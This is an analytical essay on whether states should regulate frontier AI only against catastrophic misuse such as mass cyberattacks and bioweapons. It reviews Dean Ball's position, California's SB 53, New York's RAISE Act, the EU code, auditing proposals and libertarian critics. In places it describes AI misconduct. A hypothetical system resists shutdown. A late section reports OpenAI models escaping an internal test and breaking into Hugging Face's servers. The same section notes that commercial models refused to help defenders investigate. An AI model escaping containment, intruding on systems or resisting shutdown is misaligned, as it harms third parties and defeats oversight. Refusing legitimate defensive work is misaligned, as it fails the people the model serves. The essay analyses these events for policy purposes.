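# Catastrophic Risk as a Ground for State Intervention in AI: Mass Cyberattacks, Bioweapons and Market Incentives

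## The argument in outline and the terms it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some people who distrust regulation in general would leave most questions about AI to markets and existing law. They make a single exception, supporting state action against catastrophes, such as a mass cyberattack or a biological attack, that somebody might carry out with a model's help. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, supports this exception in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) and rejects almost every other proposal for AI regulation. The economic argument for it is that a company can lose at most what it is worth, while a catastrophe could cost everyone else many times that, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. Some critics think markets, courts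 and better defences can cope without the exception. Others think it leaves out dangers at least as serious.

The idea of special rules for the most advanced models took shape in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, called for safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. The Biden administration then got seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments, and 28 governments, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a first bill in 2024 and then convened an expert group, whose recommendations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, legislators tried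 to put into law with SB 53 in 2025. New York followed that December. The Trump administration, meanwhile, spent months dismissing such worries and trying to override state AI safety laws. The mood in Washington changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes what followed: an executive order for voluntary testing of new models under the National Security Agency, talk among senior officials of compulsory licences like those for medicines, and on 12 June an export-control order that in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 from the public.

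### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Frontier AI could help a person or group cause a catastrophe. What matters here is uplift, meaning how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools they could use. Researchers dispute how large the uplift is, and the evidence for cyberattacks differs from the evidence for biology.

2. Most of the loss would fall on outsiders: the patients of a paralysed hospital, say, who never dealt with the company that built the model. Hardly anyone denies this. Critics do point out that the developer would suffer too, through lost customers and a collapsing share price.

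3. Markets and courts therefore give developers too little reason to prevent the catastrophe. Here the dispute is whether the gap in incentives is real, whether companies' actual conduct bears it out, and whether liability and insurance could close it without a regulator.

4. The state can reduce the risk at acceptable cost. Doubters ask whether restricting models protects people better than strengthening hospitals, software and disease surveillance would. They also fear government failure, that is, state action that leaves matters worse than inaction would, through ignorance, capture by interests or abuse of power.

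5. Other harms from AI lack these features and so do not justify special intervention. People who worry about AI systems escaping human control, among other dangers, reject this.

If all five claims hold, the state should act against catastrophic misuse of AI and leave other harms to ordinary law. The claim about other harms supports only the limit on state action; without it, the case for acting against catastrophes still holds. The position is therefore open to objections from two sides. A libertarian can deny that state action will do any good, while a supporter of broader regulation can accept everything about catastrophes and ask why the same reasoning should not extend to other harms.

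### The economic and legal concepts

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. A bar that plays music until three in the morning earns money from its customers but keeps the neighbours awake, and because nobody inside compensates them, the music stays louder than it otherwise would. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines the term in much the same way, yet classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as risks with an "internalized" reach, where the harm stays mostly with those directly involved. This classification is hard to follow, because people who fall ill in a deliberate epidemic have bought nothing from the developer and have no dealings with the attacker. On the usual definition, their losses are external.

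A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A street lamp lights the pavement even for households that refused to contribute, so every household has a reason to let the others pay, and the street may stay dark. Protection from epidemics is also a public good, because a laboratory that spots an outbreak early protects people who never funded it. An externality gives the state a reason to change what developers do, whereas a missing public good gives it a reason to pay for defences itself, and that reason would hold even if no AI company existed.

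Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A plumber who leaves a joint loose and floods the flat below must pay for the neighbour's ceiling, so he has a reason to check the joint. A negligence rule makes him pay only if he was careless, while strict liability makes him pay even if he was careful. Both rules shift the cost from the neighbour to the plumber without requiring an inspector, but they work only if he can pay. Lawyers call someone who could not pay the full damages judgment-proof, and the worry about frontier AI is that a large enough disaster would make even a very rich company judgment-proof.

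A thief who hires a van to carry off stolen televisions misuses the van, though the hire firm took no part in the theft and may have had no way to foresee it. Catastrophic misuse also involves a supplier, a user and a victim, but the user is a person or group using AI to cause mass death or damage in the billions of dollars. An AI company can test beforehand what its model will help with, while a van-hire firm can't test its customers' plans. But Anderljung and Korinek note that whether a request is harmful can depend on context that the company never sees.

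### Misuse and loss of control

Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Chin's scheme separates the two by whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human or an AI caused it. A biological attack carried out with a model's help is intentional and caused by a human, while a system that resists shutdown may do great damage that no person intended.

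Ball limits his exception to human misuse and is sceptical that AI will turn on humanity of its own accord. The incentive argument alone does not justify that limit. If a company will underspend on preventing a disaster because outsiders would bear most of the loss, it will do so whether the cause is a terrorist or a malfunction. Excluding loss of control therefore requires a further reason, such as that it is too unlikely or too speculative to legislate about.

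In practice the distinction can also be unclear. Someone may set an AI agent to attack a target, then leave the agent to choose its own methods and perhaps its next victims. The resulting attack may not be the one that person intended.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Legislators have had to put numbers on the word. Under the State of California's SB 53 (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

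- the model provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition appears to cover a cyberattack only if no human is supervising the model. If a gang used a model to break into hospital networks and directed it throughout, the attack would appear to fall outside the definition, even though it is a clear case of cyber misuse. The attack would fall inside if the gang started the model and left it alone. The legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" without this limit. The definition therefore matches the argument for intervention closely on biological weapons but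 only partly on cyberattacks. It also goes beyond that argument by including loss of control.

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift. The act also sets size limits. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

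New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definition. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), excludes a fall in share value from property damage, so a stock-market panic alone could not amount to a catastrophe. The act's main fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to large developers that fail to publish or report what they must, make misleading statements, or break their own published safety rules. The act sets no fine for causing the billion-dollar harm it defines, which will surprise readers who came to the subject through the incentive argument. Victims get no new right to sue, though they keep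 any rights they already had.

The European Union's term is systemic risk. The EU's AI Act reserves it for risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that could significantly affect the European market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four such risks that companies following the code must always assess:

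- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The European code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage for the risks on its list. Instead, it gives some features that tend to mark a systemic risk, such as speed, irreversibility, and the ability of a few actors to do disproportionate harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the AI Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The duties begin at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Harmful manipulation is on the European list but not in the California and New York definitions, and a defender of the narrow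 exception would presumably remove it.

Scholars often use a much higher threshold than any of these texts. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths, tens of thousands of times the American figure of 50, which a single airliner crash can exceed. Two people who both say they favour acting only against "catastrophic" AI risk may therefore have very different events in mind.

### What a state can do

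Cyberattacks and the release of pathogens are already crimes, and Anderljung and Korinek think that pursuing the attackers is the right response to many harms. But they give three reasons for the state to act earlier, on the companies that develop and release models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards against misuse are hard to make reliable, and capabilities spread fast once a model is released. As evidence on safeguards, they cite a study in which researchers stripped the safety filters from an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) for less than $200.

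The lightest measure is for governments to fund resilience, which places no duty on developers. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from an attack, whatever tool the attacker used. Governments can strengthen it by paying for disease surveillance or the repair of vulnerable software. They can also help potential victims warn one another. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Bullock analyses, would renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

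SB 53's disclosure rules require large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise the results of those assessments when they release a new model. Incident reporting rules also require developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger. Both duties give outsiders information to judge a company by, but neither requires the company to make its model safer.

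Independent verification goes further, because outside experts check whether a company's safety claims are true. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require it, by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts only in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The draft federal bill would make the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a regulator in its own right and have it license the auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest.

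A legislature can also change liability rules, for example by giving victims a clearer right to sue or by making developers pay damages regardless of fault. Anderljung and Korinek expect that holding companies liable for reckless releases would probably require new legislation. The burden of such a rule depends on its terms. Companies would not need prior permission, but a strict version could cost them more than any audit.

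The heaviest interventions let the state decide whether a model may reach the public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a bill that senators from both parties were negotiating in September 2026. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold. The June order against Fable 5 had much the same effect without a statute written for the purpose, and Bullock objects that the order gave Anthropic no due process.

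Licensing and blocking place the burden of proof on different sides. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered requiring a licence to release frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. A developer would then have to satisfy the regulator before releasing any model, whereas under a power to block it could release a model unless the government intervened. Blocking a release may hurt one company badly, but licensing burdens every company and every model. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek would still put the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines, because the industry has far more technical expertise than the officials who would otherwise have to prove a model unsafe.

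## The case for intervening only against catastrophic misuse

Ball set out the position on Hyperdimensional in May 2026, while he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He calls himself a classical liberal who tolerates the state because civilisation has so far been impossible without it, and a conservative wary of grand schemes to remake society. He opposes new laws on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation, any pause in AI development, and taxes or rules meant to protect jobs from AI. He favours repealing laws that hold back robots or self-driving cars.

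Ball gives four reasons for treating catastrophes differently. One is that mass death and destruction are very bad. Another comes from political theory. National defence is a large part of why people have a state, so an attack on a country's hospitals, banks or power plants is the state's business even on a minimal view of its role. A third, economic reason is the gap in incentives. Ball imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth only $800 billion and would be insolvent long before it had paid.

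He thinks the most important reason may be practical. Once a model can serve as a weapon, American security agencies will intervene, and he fears they will try to keep the best models for themselves and a few approved users. Many libertarians share that fear, he writes, but most have responded by denying that the catastrophic risks exist, which at best delays intervention a little. He would rather concede the state a defined role and fight over its limits. He borrows a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control but not too much.

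Much of the case is therefore about limiting the state, and it would hold even if AI companies had perfectly good incentives. If officials are going to step in anyway, someone who distrusts them has good reason to design the rules first. The prediction soon came true. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Ball reports that after the withdrawal of Fable 5, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get permission to release more widely. Ball had by then agreed to join OpenAI but had not yet started.

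In the comments on Hyperdimensional, Congressman Don Beyer asked Ball why he was so sceptical of existential risk when several leading figures in AI were not. Ball replied that researchers had made more progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, than many of them expected a decade ago. He also thinks that no single system will know everything, since a chip manufacturer that uses AI agents, for example, will insist that its data never reach a competitor. He added that intelligence is very valuable but does not solve every practical problem. He conceded that an AI might plausibly design a pathogen that could wipe out humanity, but said that the biosecurity measures he already supports against human attackers would help there too. He was much less certain about jobs, but saw no sense in designing a remedy for a problem that might not exist.

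### Why government should usually wait

Ball explained his general rule on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. He had recently left the White House after five months as a senior policy adviser, and Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* describes him as the primary staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball argued that government in a democracy is meant to be reactive, with officials responding to what the public wants.

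Ball worries that early rules create path dependency, in which a choice made now narrows later ones. One of his examples is an AI system that can learn new skills after its release. If engineers achieve this by letting the model keep far more text in view at once, today's approach to governing models would need little change. But if the model updates its own parameters as it works, people would soon be using a different model from the one a regulator tested. Ball does not want to write a law that assumes either outcome. He also gives the example of open-weight models, which he entered the field to defend because he thought wide access would keep a few AI companies from becoming too powerful. He concedes that they might turn out to be a terrible idea.

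The interviewer objected that a government that waits until the danger is plain may not have time to build the institutions it needs, whereas one that acts early can try out rules and correct them. Ball replied, in part, that he will bet his own money on a forecast that he would not turn into law, because a law binds people who may disagree and he distrusts his own intuitions.

Ball does make exceptions for well-defined threats. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so the American government has already set standards for a replacement, and Apple has built one into its messaging service. Ball considers biological and cyber threats similar, if more diffuse, and wants governments to develop disease surveillance and AI-assisted cyberdefence before they are needed. He also told Wiblin, his interviewer, that insurance, liability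 and markets may not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes. He thinks these are the risks government is best placed to address.

This exception does not justify everything Ball later asked for. A well-defined biological threat is a good reason to pay for disease surveillance, but it does not by itself justify putting inspectors inside an AI company. In the interview, Ball himself said that the defences were worth building now, but that too much was still unknown about how to govern AI systems as a whole. His case for overseeing the companies is instead that disclosure and monitoring would be useful in almost any future and that, as he argued more forcefully in 2026, the state would otherwise take over.

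### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Ball applied the rule to two California bills and reached opposite conclusions. He began writing against SB 1047 in February 2024, the day after its text came out, when he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

Ball's early objections appear in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). The bill would have made developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability", whether acting alone or at a user's request. Ball thought no maker of a general-purpose tool could promise that. He asked whether Apple's founders would have bothered to start the company in the 1970s if they had needed to guarantee that nobody would commit a serious crime with their computers. He dismissed the bill's passages about models escaping from data centres as science fiction.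 He also feared that nobody could publish an open-weight model at the frontier, because developers would need to be able to shut off a user's access. On another Lawfare podcast, he described the bill as one state's effort to legislate for all Americans.

He also distrusted the regulator that the original bill would have created. He told 80,000 Hours that teachers' unions, actors and therapists would try to use such a body for their own purposes once AI threatened their jobs, and that its work on catastrophes would suffer. He thought the laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health care were an early sign of this.

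Ball liked the bill better after it was amended, but he still moderately opposed it. He thought the liability provisions were premature, disliked defining the covered models by training compute, and was less sure than the bill's supporters about what the catastrophic risks were. About a month after the last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. After using it a little, Ball concluded that superhuman coding, or at the very least superhuman mathematics, was not far off.

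That changed his view of the timing, and by September 2025 he supported SB 53. When Newsom signed it, the California Governor's Office (2025) quoted the leaders of his expert group, who said the act moved towards their principle of "trust but verify". Unlike SB 1047, it requires disclosure from developers rather than a guarantee. Ball expects disclosure to improve companies' conduct as well as inform the public, because a company will think harder about a document that a court may later hold against it. Reason Foundation, another group sceptical of regulation, also supports the act in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which praises it for leaving room to experiment.

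SB 53 still contains the compute threshold, which Ball had tried to keep out, and the reference to models that evade their developers' control, which he had also objected to. He evidently found both tolerable in a law that requires so little of companies.

### Independent verification

To address the limits of disclosure, Ball proposes independent verification by private experts licensed by the government. He worked on the idea before and after his time at the White House with Fathom, a nonprofit that calls such verifiers "independent verification organisations". He credits much of the idea to the law professor Gillian Hadfield and to Jack Clark, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI while both were at OpenAI. In 2025 Ball said he was only 65 to 70 per cent happy with their version.

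On 4 May 2026 he made the case for audits in the *New York Times* with Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's White House adviser on AI. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), their article called for mandatory safety audits of frontier models and tighter export controls on advanced AI chips, and urged left and right not to make catastrophic risk a partisan fight.

Ball's June essay describes the design more fully. Auditors would start from each developer's published safety framework and test whether the company follows it. They would also examine how the company governs the use of its models to build better models. Government would license the auditors, perhaps one body for cyber risks and another for biological ones. It could then require the largest developers to be certified, or leave certification optional and reward it with government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. Ball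 expects that even without a requirement, an uncertified developer would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers.

He prefers private auditors to civil servants because the work requires hiring top technical experts, whom government pay scales rarely attract, and buying large amounts of computing power quickly. Foreign governments might also trust a private body more than a US government agency, and that trust could spare American companies some duplicate regulation in Europe. His model is banking, where a supervisor who sees something that breaks no rule but could get out of hand can issue a confidential "matter requiring attention", then return in six months to check what the bank has done about it.

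Banking is also the precedent for regulating companies and not individual models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for this approach, which points out that American law already regulates the firm in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Ball adds reasons specific to AI:

- Developers produce many models, and a capability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in a year, so a threshold based on training compute soon goes out of date.
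- A model may be dangerous while the company is still using it only internally.
- Future models may change every day, or differ from one user to the next.

He has helped propose research spending as the threshold instead. According to Wiblin's summary, companies track this spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, and if anything they are inclined to overstate it.

A company could pass its audit by writing a weak safety plan and following it faithfully. Ball accepts this criticism, but answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the leading developers are best placed to write good ones for now. He argues that auditors who worked closely with several companies would learn quickly, and that common standards might follow within a few years. That is a fair reason to begin with the companies' own plans, but until common standards exist, a company could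 still pass with a weak plan.

Stout (2026), a market-minded critic, doubts in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that the scheme keeps the state at a distance. Verifiers would need licences, access to secret systems, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates, so the whole arrangement would involve state power. Ball can accept this, because he wants a buffer between the state and the companies and has never proposed doing without the state. Stout's other objection is harder to answer. The companies would pay the auditors who judge them, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

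*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had suggested some safeguards in January. The paper lists Ball as a coauthor under the Foundation for American Innovation, but notes that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim. Under its proposals, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. On the central problem of who pays, the paper only recommends exploring alternatives.

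The same paper sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they deserve. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the top level the auditor could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged the upper two not yet feasible. So an audit done soon could catch carelessness and some false claims but might well miss a company set on deceiving the auditor.

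Private auditors would also check for far more than catastrophic risks, including addiction to AI, chatbots that facilitate self-harm, and ordinary errors that hurt users. Ball himself opposes laws on "algorithmic addiction". He warned that interest groups could press the SB 1047 regulator to widen its remit, and they could do the same to a private auditor. A statute could guard against that by limiting what the certificate covers. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would license such auditors, according to Fortune (2026).

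Ball's new employer would be one of the companies under audit, and he says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all voiced support for the broad idea. He had been writing about the idea for about 18 months by June 2026, so the job does not explain the proposal. The companies' support is still relevant to judging how demanding the audits would be.

### Anthropic's earlier version

Anthropic made a similar argument in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, a month after the veto of SB 1047. It urged governments to act within eighteen months against catastrophic risks, with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as its main examples. Companies would have to publish their safety policies, and the rules would be simple, narrow and designed to reward good policies. Anthropic warned that delay could lead to hasty, badly designed rules, and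 Ball has a similar fear about what the state will do once it takes notice.

*Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, reports that Anthropic then became an early supporter of SB 53, though it said it would prefer a consistent federal approach. By June 2026 the company had gone much further, proposing a global agreement on how development might be slowed, with a way to verify that competitors were complying, according to Frank Cilluffo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. It said it worried that AI able to build itself could arrive before most institutions were ready. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Ball also wants outside evaluators but opposes a pause. Anthropic's concern now extends well beyond misuse.

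### Whether the incentive argument singles out catastrophes

Ball's economic reason applies to much more than catastrophes. A company has too little incentive to prevent a harm whenever it expects to pay less than the harm costs other people, and bankruptcy is only one way that can happen. Suppose fraudsters use a model to cheat ten million people out of $300 each. The victims lose $3 billion, which a company worth $800 billion could easily pay. But few of them could prove which model the fraudsters had used, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $300. If courts made the company pay for one per cent of the damage, it would lose $30 million. The victims of Ball's imagined cyberattack would recover a larger share if they won in court and took everything the company had.

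The incentive argument alone implies that the state should also act against large harms that courts can't trace. Ball opposes this, so he has to rely on his other reasons to rule it out. His appeal to national defence only partly rules out action against the fraud, because protecting people from theft is as old a function of the state as protecting them from invasion. His prediction about the security agencies concerns models that those agencies would want or fear, and is irrelevant to whether fraud victims need help.

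His remarks about reactive government suggest a better dividing line, though he doesn't draw it himself. When a harm consists of many small cases, courts and legislators can study the early ones and respond before most of the damage is done. They can't do that if the first case kills a million people. The state therefore has a reason to act in advance against harms that come all at once, but it can leave the fraud to ordinary law, provided that ordinary law does respond.

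Ball has been less consistent about that proviso. In September 2025 he expected lawsuits to help govern AI by making companies pay for harms their products cause. In the May 2026 essay he wrote that he despised the idea of judges and juries second-guessing the design of algorithms, and complained that American tort law was heading that way. He could hold both views if he thinks only some kinds of lawsuit are sound. But his case for leaving ordinary harms to the courts gets weaker as he limits what he wants courts to do.

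Loss of control falls on the catastrophic side of this line, since a system that escaped its developers could also do irreparable damage the first time. Ball leaves it out mainly because he thinks it improbable, which is hard to reconcile with his view that government is best suited to unlikely catastrophes. He also objects to the measures it would require. In the interview he argued that taking rogue AI seriously would mean surveillance of the world's computing power, licences to buy it in large amounts, and something close to global government. The interviewer replied that a person who put the risk at ten per cent could ask for less drastic measures, such as research into how models work internally, disclosure by companies, and monitoring of AI systems by other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of these would help in many circumstances, and added that anyone who believes in catastrophic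 misuse needs to do many of the same things. His June proposal would have auditors examine companies' use of AI to improve AI, a central worry of people who fear loss of control.

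## The case for relying on markets, existing law and stronger defences

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, distrusts regulation as much as Ball does and is slower to make exceptions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also oppose most restrictions on AI models, but they want the government to spend heavily on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, while Thierer wants it to do little.

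### Permissionless innovation

Permissionless innovation means that people may build and sell new things without first asking the state. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach to policy. According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. On this view, a prosecutor doesn't need an AI statute to charge someone who shuts down a hospital's network, because that is a crime whatever tool the attacker used.

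Supporters also expect companies to protect their own value. Tabarrok (2024), defending *AI Regulation is Unsafe* against critics in the comments, argued that firms weigh future costs better than governments do. He gave the example of a farmer about to retire, who preserves his soil because a buyer would pay less for ruined land, whereas a politician near the end of a final term has no such incentive. But the farm's buyer would bear the cost of bad soil, while someone who buys shares in an AI company would bear the losses of strangers in an epidemic only so far as a court made the company pay. Tabarrok granted that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, and asked whether anyone could rely on government to improve them. Companies' own promises are an uncertain substitute. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules,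 each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years.

Thierer mainly argues that rules written in ignorance do harm. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration might let companies release advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. Thierer and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after Europe did, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Chilson and Thierer cite estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. They blame officials' incentives, because the public notices when an approved drug kills someone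 but rarely notices patients who die waiting. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, whereas an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. They add that large companies can afford the paperwork and start-ups can't, and that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

This is a good argument against making every developer wait for permission. It is weaker against Ball's auditors, who would inspect companies without approving each model, and weaker still against a disclosure law. The comparison with medicines also assumes that a mistaken approval does limited damage. A bad drug harms people who take it, and the regulator can withdraw it when the first reports come in. If one release could lead to mass death among people who never used the product, the delay might be justified. Chilson and Thierer do accept a role for the state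 in voluntary testing, shared standards, early access to new models for cyber defenders, and a rapid response to concrete threats.

### How its supporters answered the events of 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* that the model had changed the political debate but not the right answer. The June order against Fable 5 had more effect on this camp. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, published two days after the order, Chilson and Thierer objected that a few officials had forced a company to take down a product with millions of users, for reasons they kept secret. They argued that developers would now hold back new models for fear of the same treatment. They asked Congress to pass a new law creating a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures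 and civilians in charge.

By July the public could use Fable 5 again, with new safeguards that more often passed requests to weaker models. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complained, as Ball had, that nobody knew what standard a model had to meet. He considers drug-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but thinks a process set up by Congress would at least oblige officials to publish their reasons and hear appeals. He wants a statute that applies only to significant risks and puts firm checks on the regulators. His position is close to Ball's, and he holds it for the same practical reason, that the executive had already stepped in.

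Thierer still opposes broader proposals. In September he and Nicholas Thielman criticized a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet department for AI and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), they called it an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. After the November elections, Thierer predicted in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that a Democratic Congress would prefer investigations to a comprehensive federal law. He expected the states would then add to a patchwork of "fear-based red tape" that burdens small companies most, and he named chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots as the growth areas. None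 of these is a catastrophic risk as the California act defines it, so Ball could agree with nearly all of Thierer's argument.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July, and that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked commercial models from Western companies to help investigate the attack, but their safeguards made them refuse. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), concludes from this that governments should assume skilled attackers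 will eventually have capable models, and should make sure that defenders have them too.

The refusals show that safeguards can hinder defenders when they don't distinguish them from attackers. But the intruder was OpenAI's own system, in a test OpenAI was running, so limits on which customers could use the model would have made no difference. The company had failed to contain its own experiment, even though its reputation was at stake. Some market-minded observers changed their view of Congress's role after the break-in. *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from the American Action Forum, another market-friendly think tank, said it was overdue for Congress to get involved.

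### The reply from *Radical Optionality*

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) answer Thierer by name and concede a good deal to him. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power kept cheap, clean electricity off the market and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. They also cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made largely obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. But nuclear physics also produced weapons, and nobody seriously argues that private citizens should be free to buy those. Winter and Bullock are concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They suspect that people who would leave such AI to the market tacitly doubt that it will become that powerful.

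Winter and Bullock's other argument is about timing, and Ball's 80,000 Hours interviewer put the same argument to him. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts late will probably act clumsily and hurt both the industry and the public. They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers and learn to test models now, while avoiding heavy restrictions. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock would accept almost any amount. In a shorter web version of the essay, they grant that developers have strong reasons to avoid disasters that would ruin their reputations, but argue that competition pushes companies to hurry and that markets deal poorly with externalities such as threats to national security.

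The comparison with weapons proves only that some technologies need special laws. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that transformative AI, unlike nuclear weapons, does not yet exist. Thierer's rule already has an exception for concrete, near-term threats, so the disagreement is over whether the state should prepare before a threat becomes concrete. The point about lead times is a strong argument for preparing early. Officials issued the order against Fable 5 less than eight weeks after the essay, with no published standard to apply, and the order looks much like the clumsy intervention that Winter and Bullock had warned about. A libertarian could still reply that an agency with experts, information and flexible powers will look for occasions to use them.

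### Thompson's case that AI is abnormal

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still consider normal technologies. They rejected the view of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but doubted its conclusion. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) writes that normal technologies produce financial bubbles and monopolies, displace some jobs and create others, and go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, as coal mining did. They also set off contests between attackers and defenders that end in a new balance. He thought AI fitted this pattern so far, with economic growth average and American unemployment under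 5 per cent.

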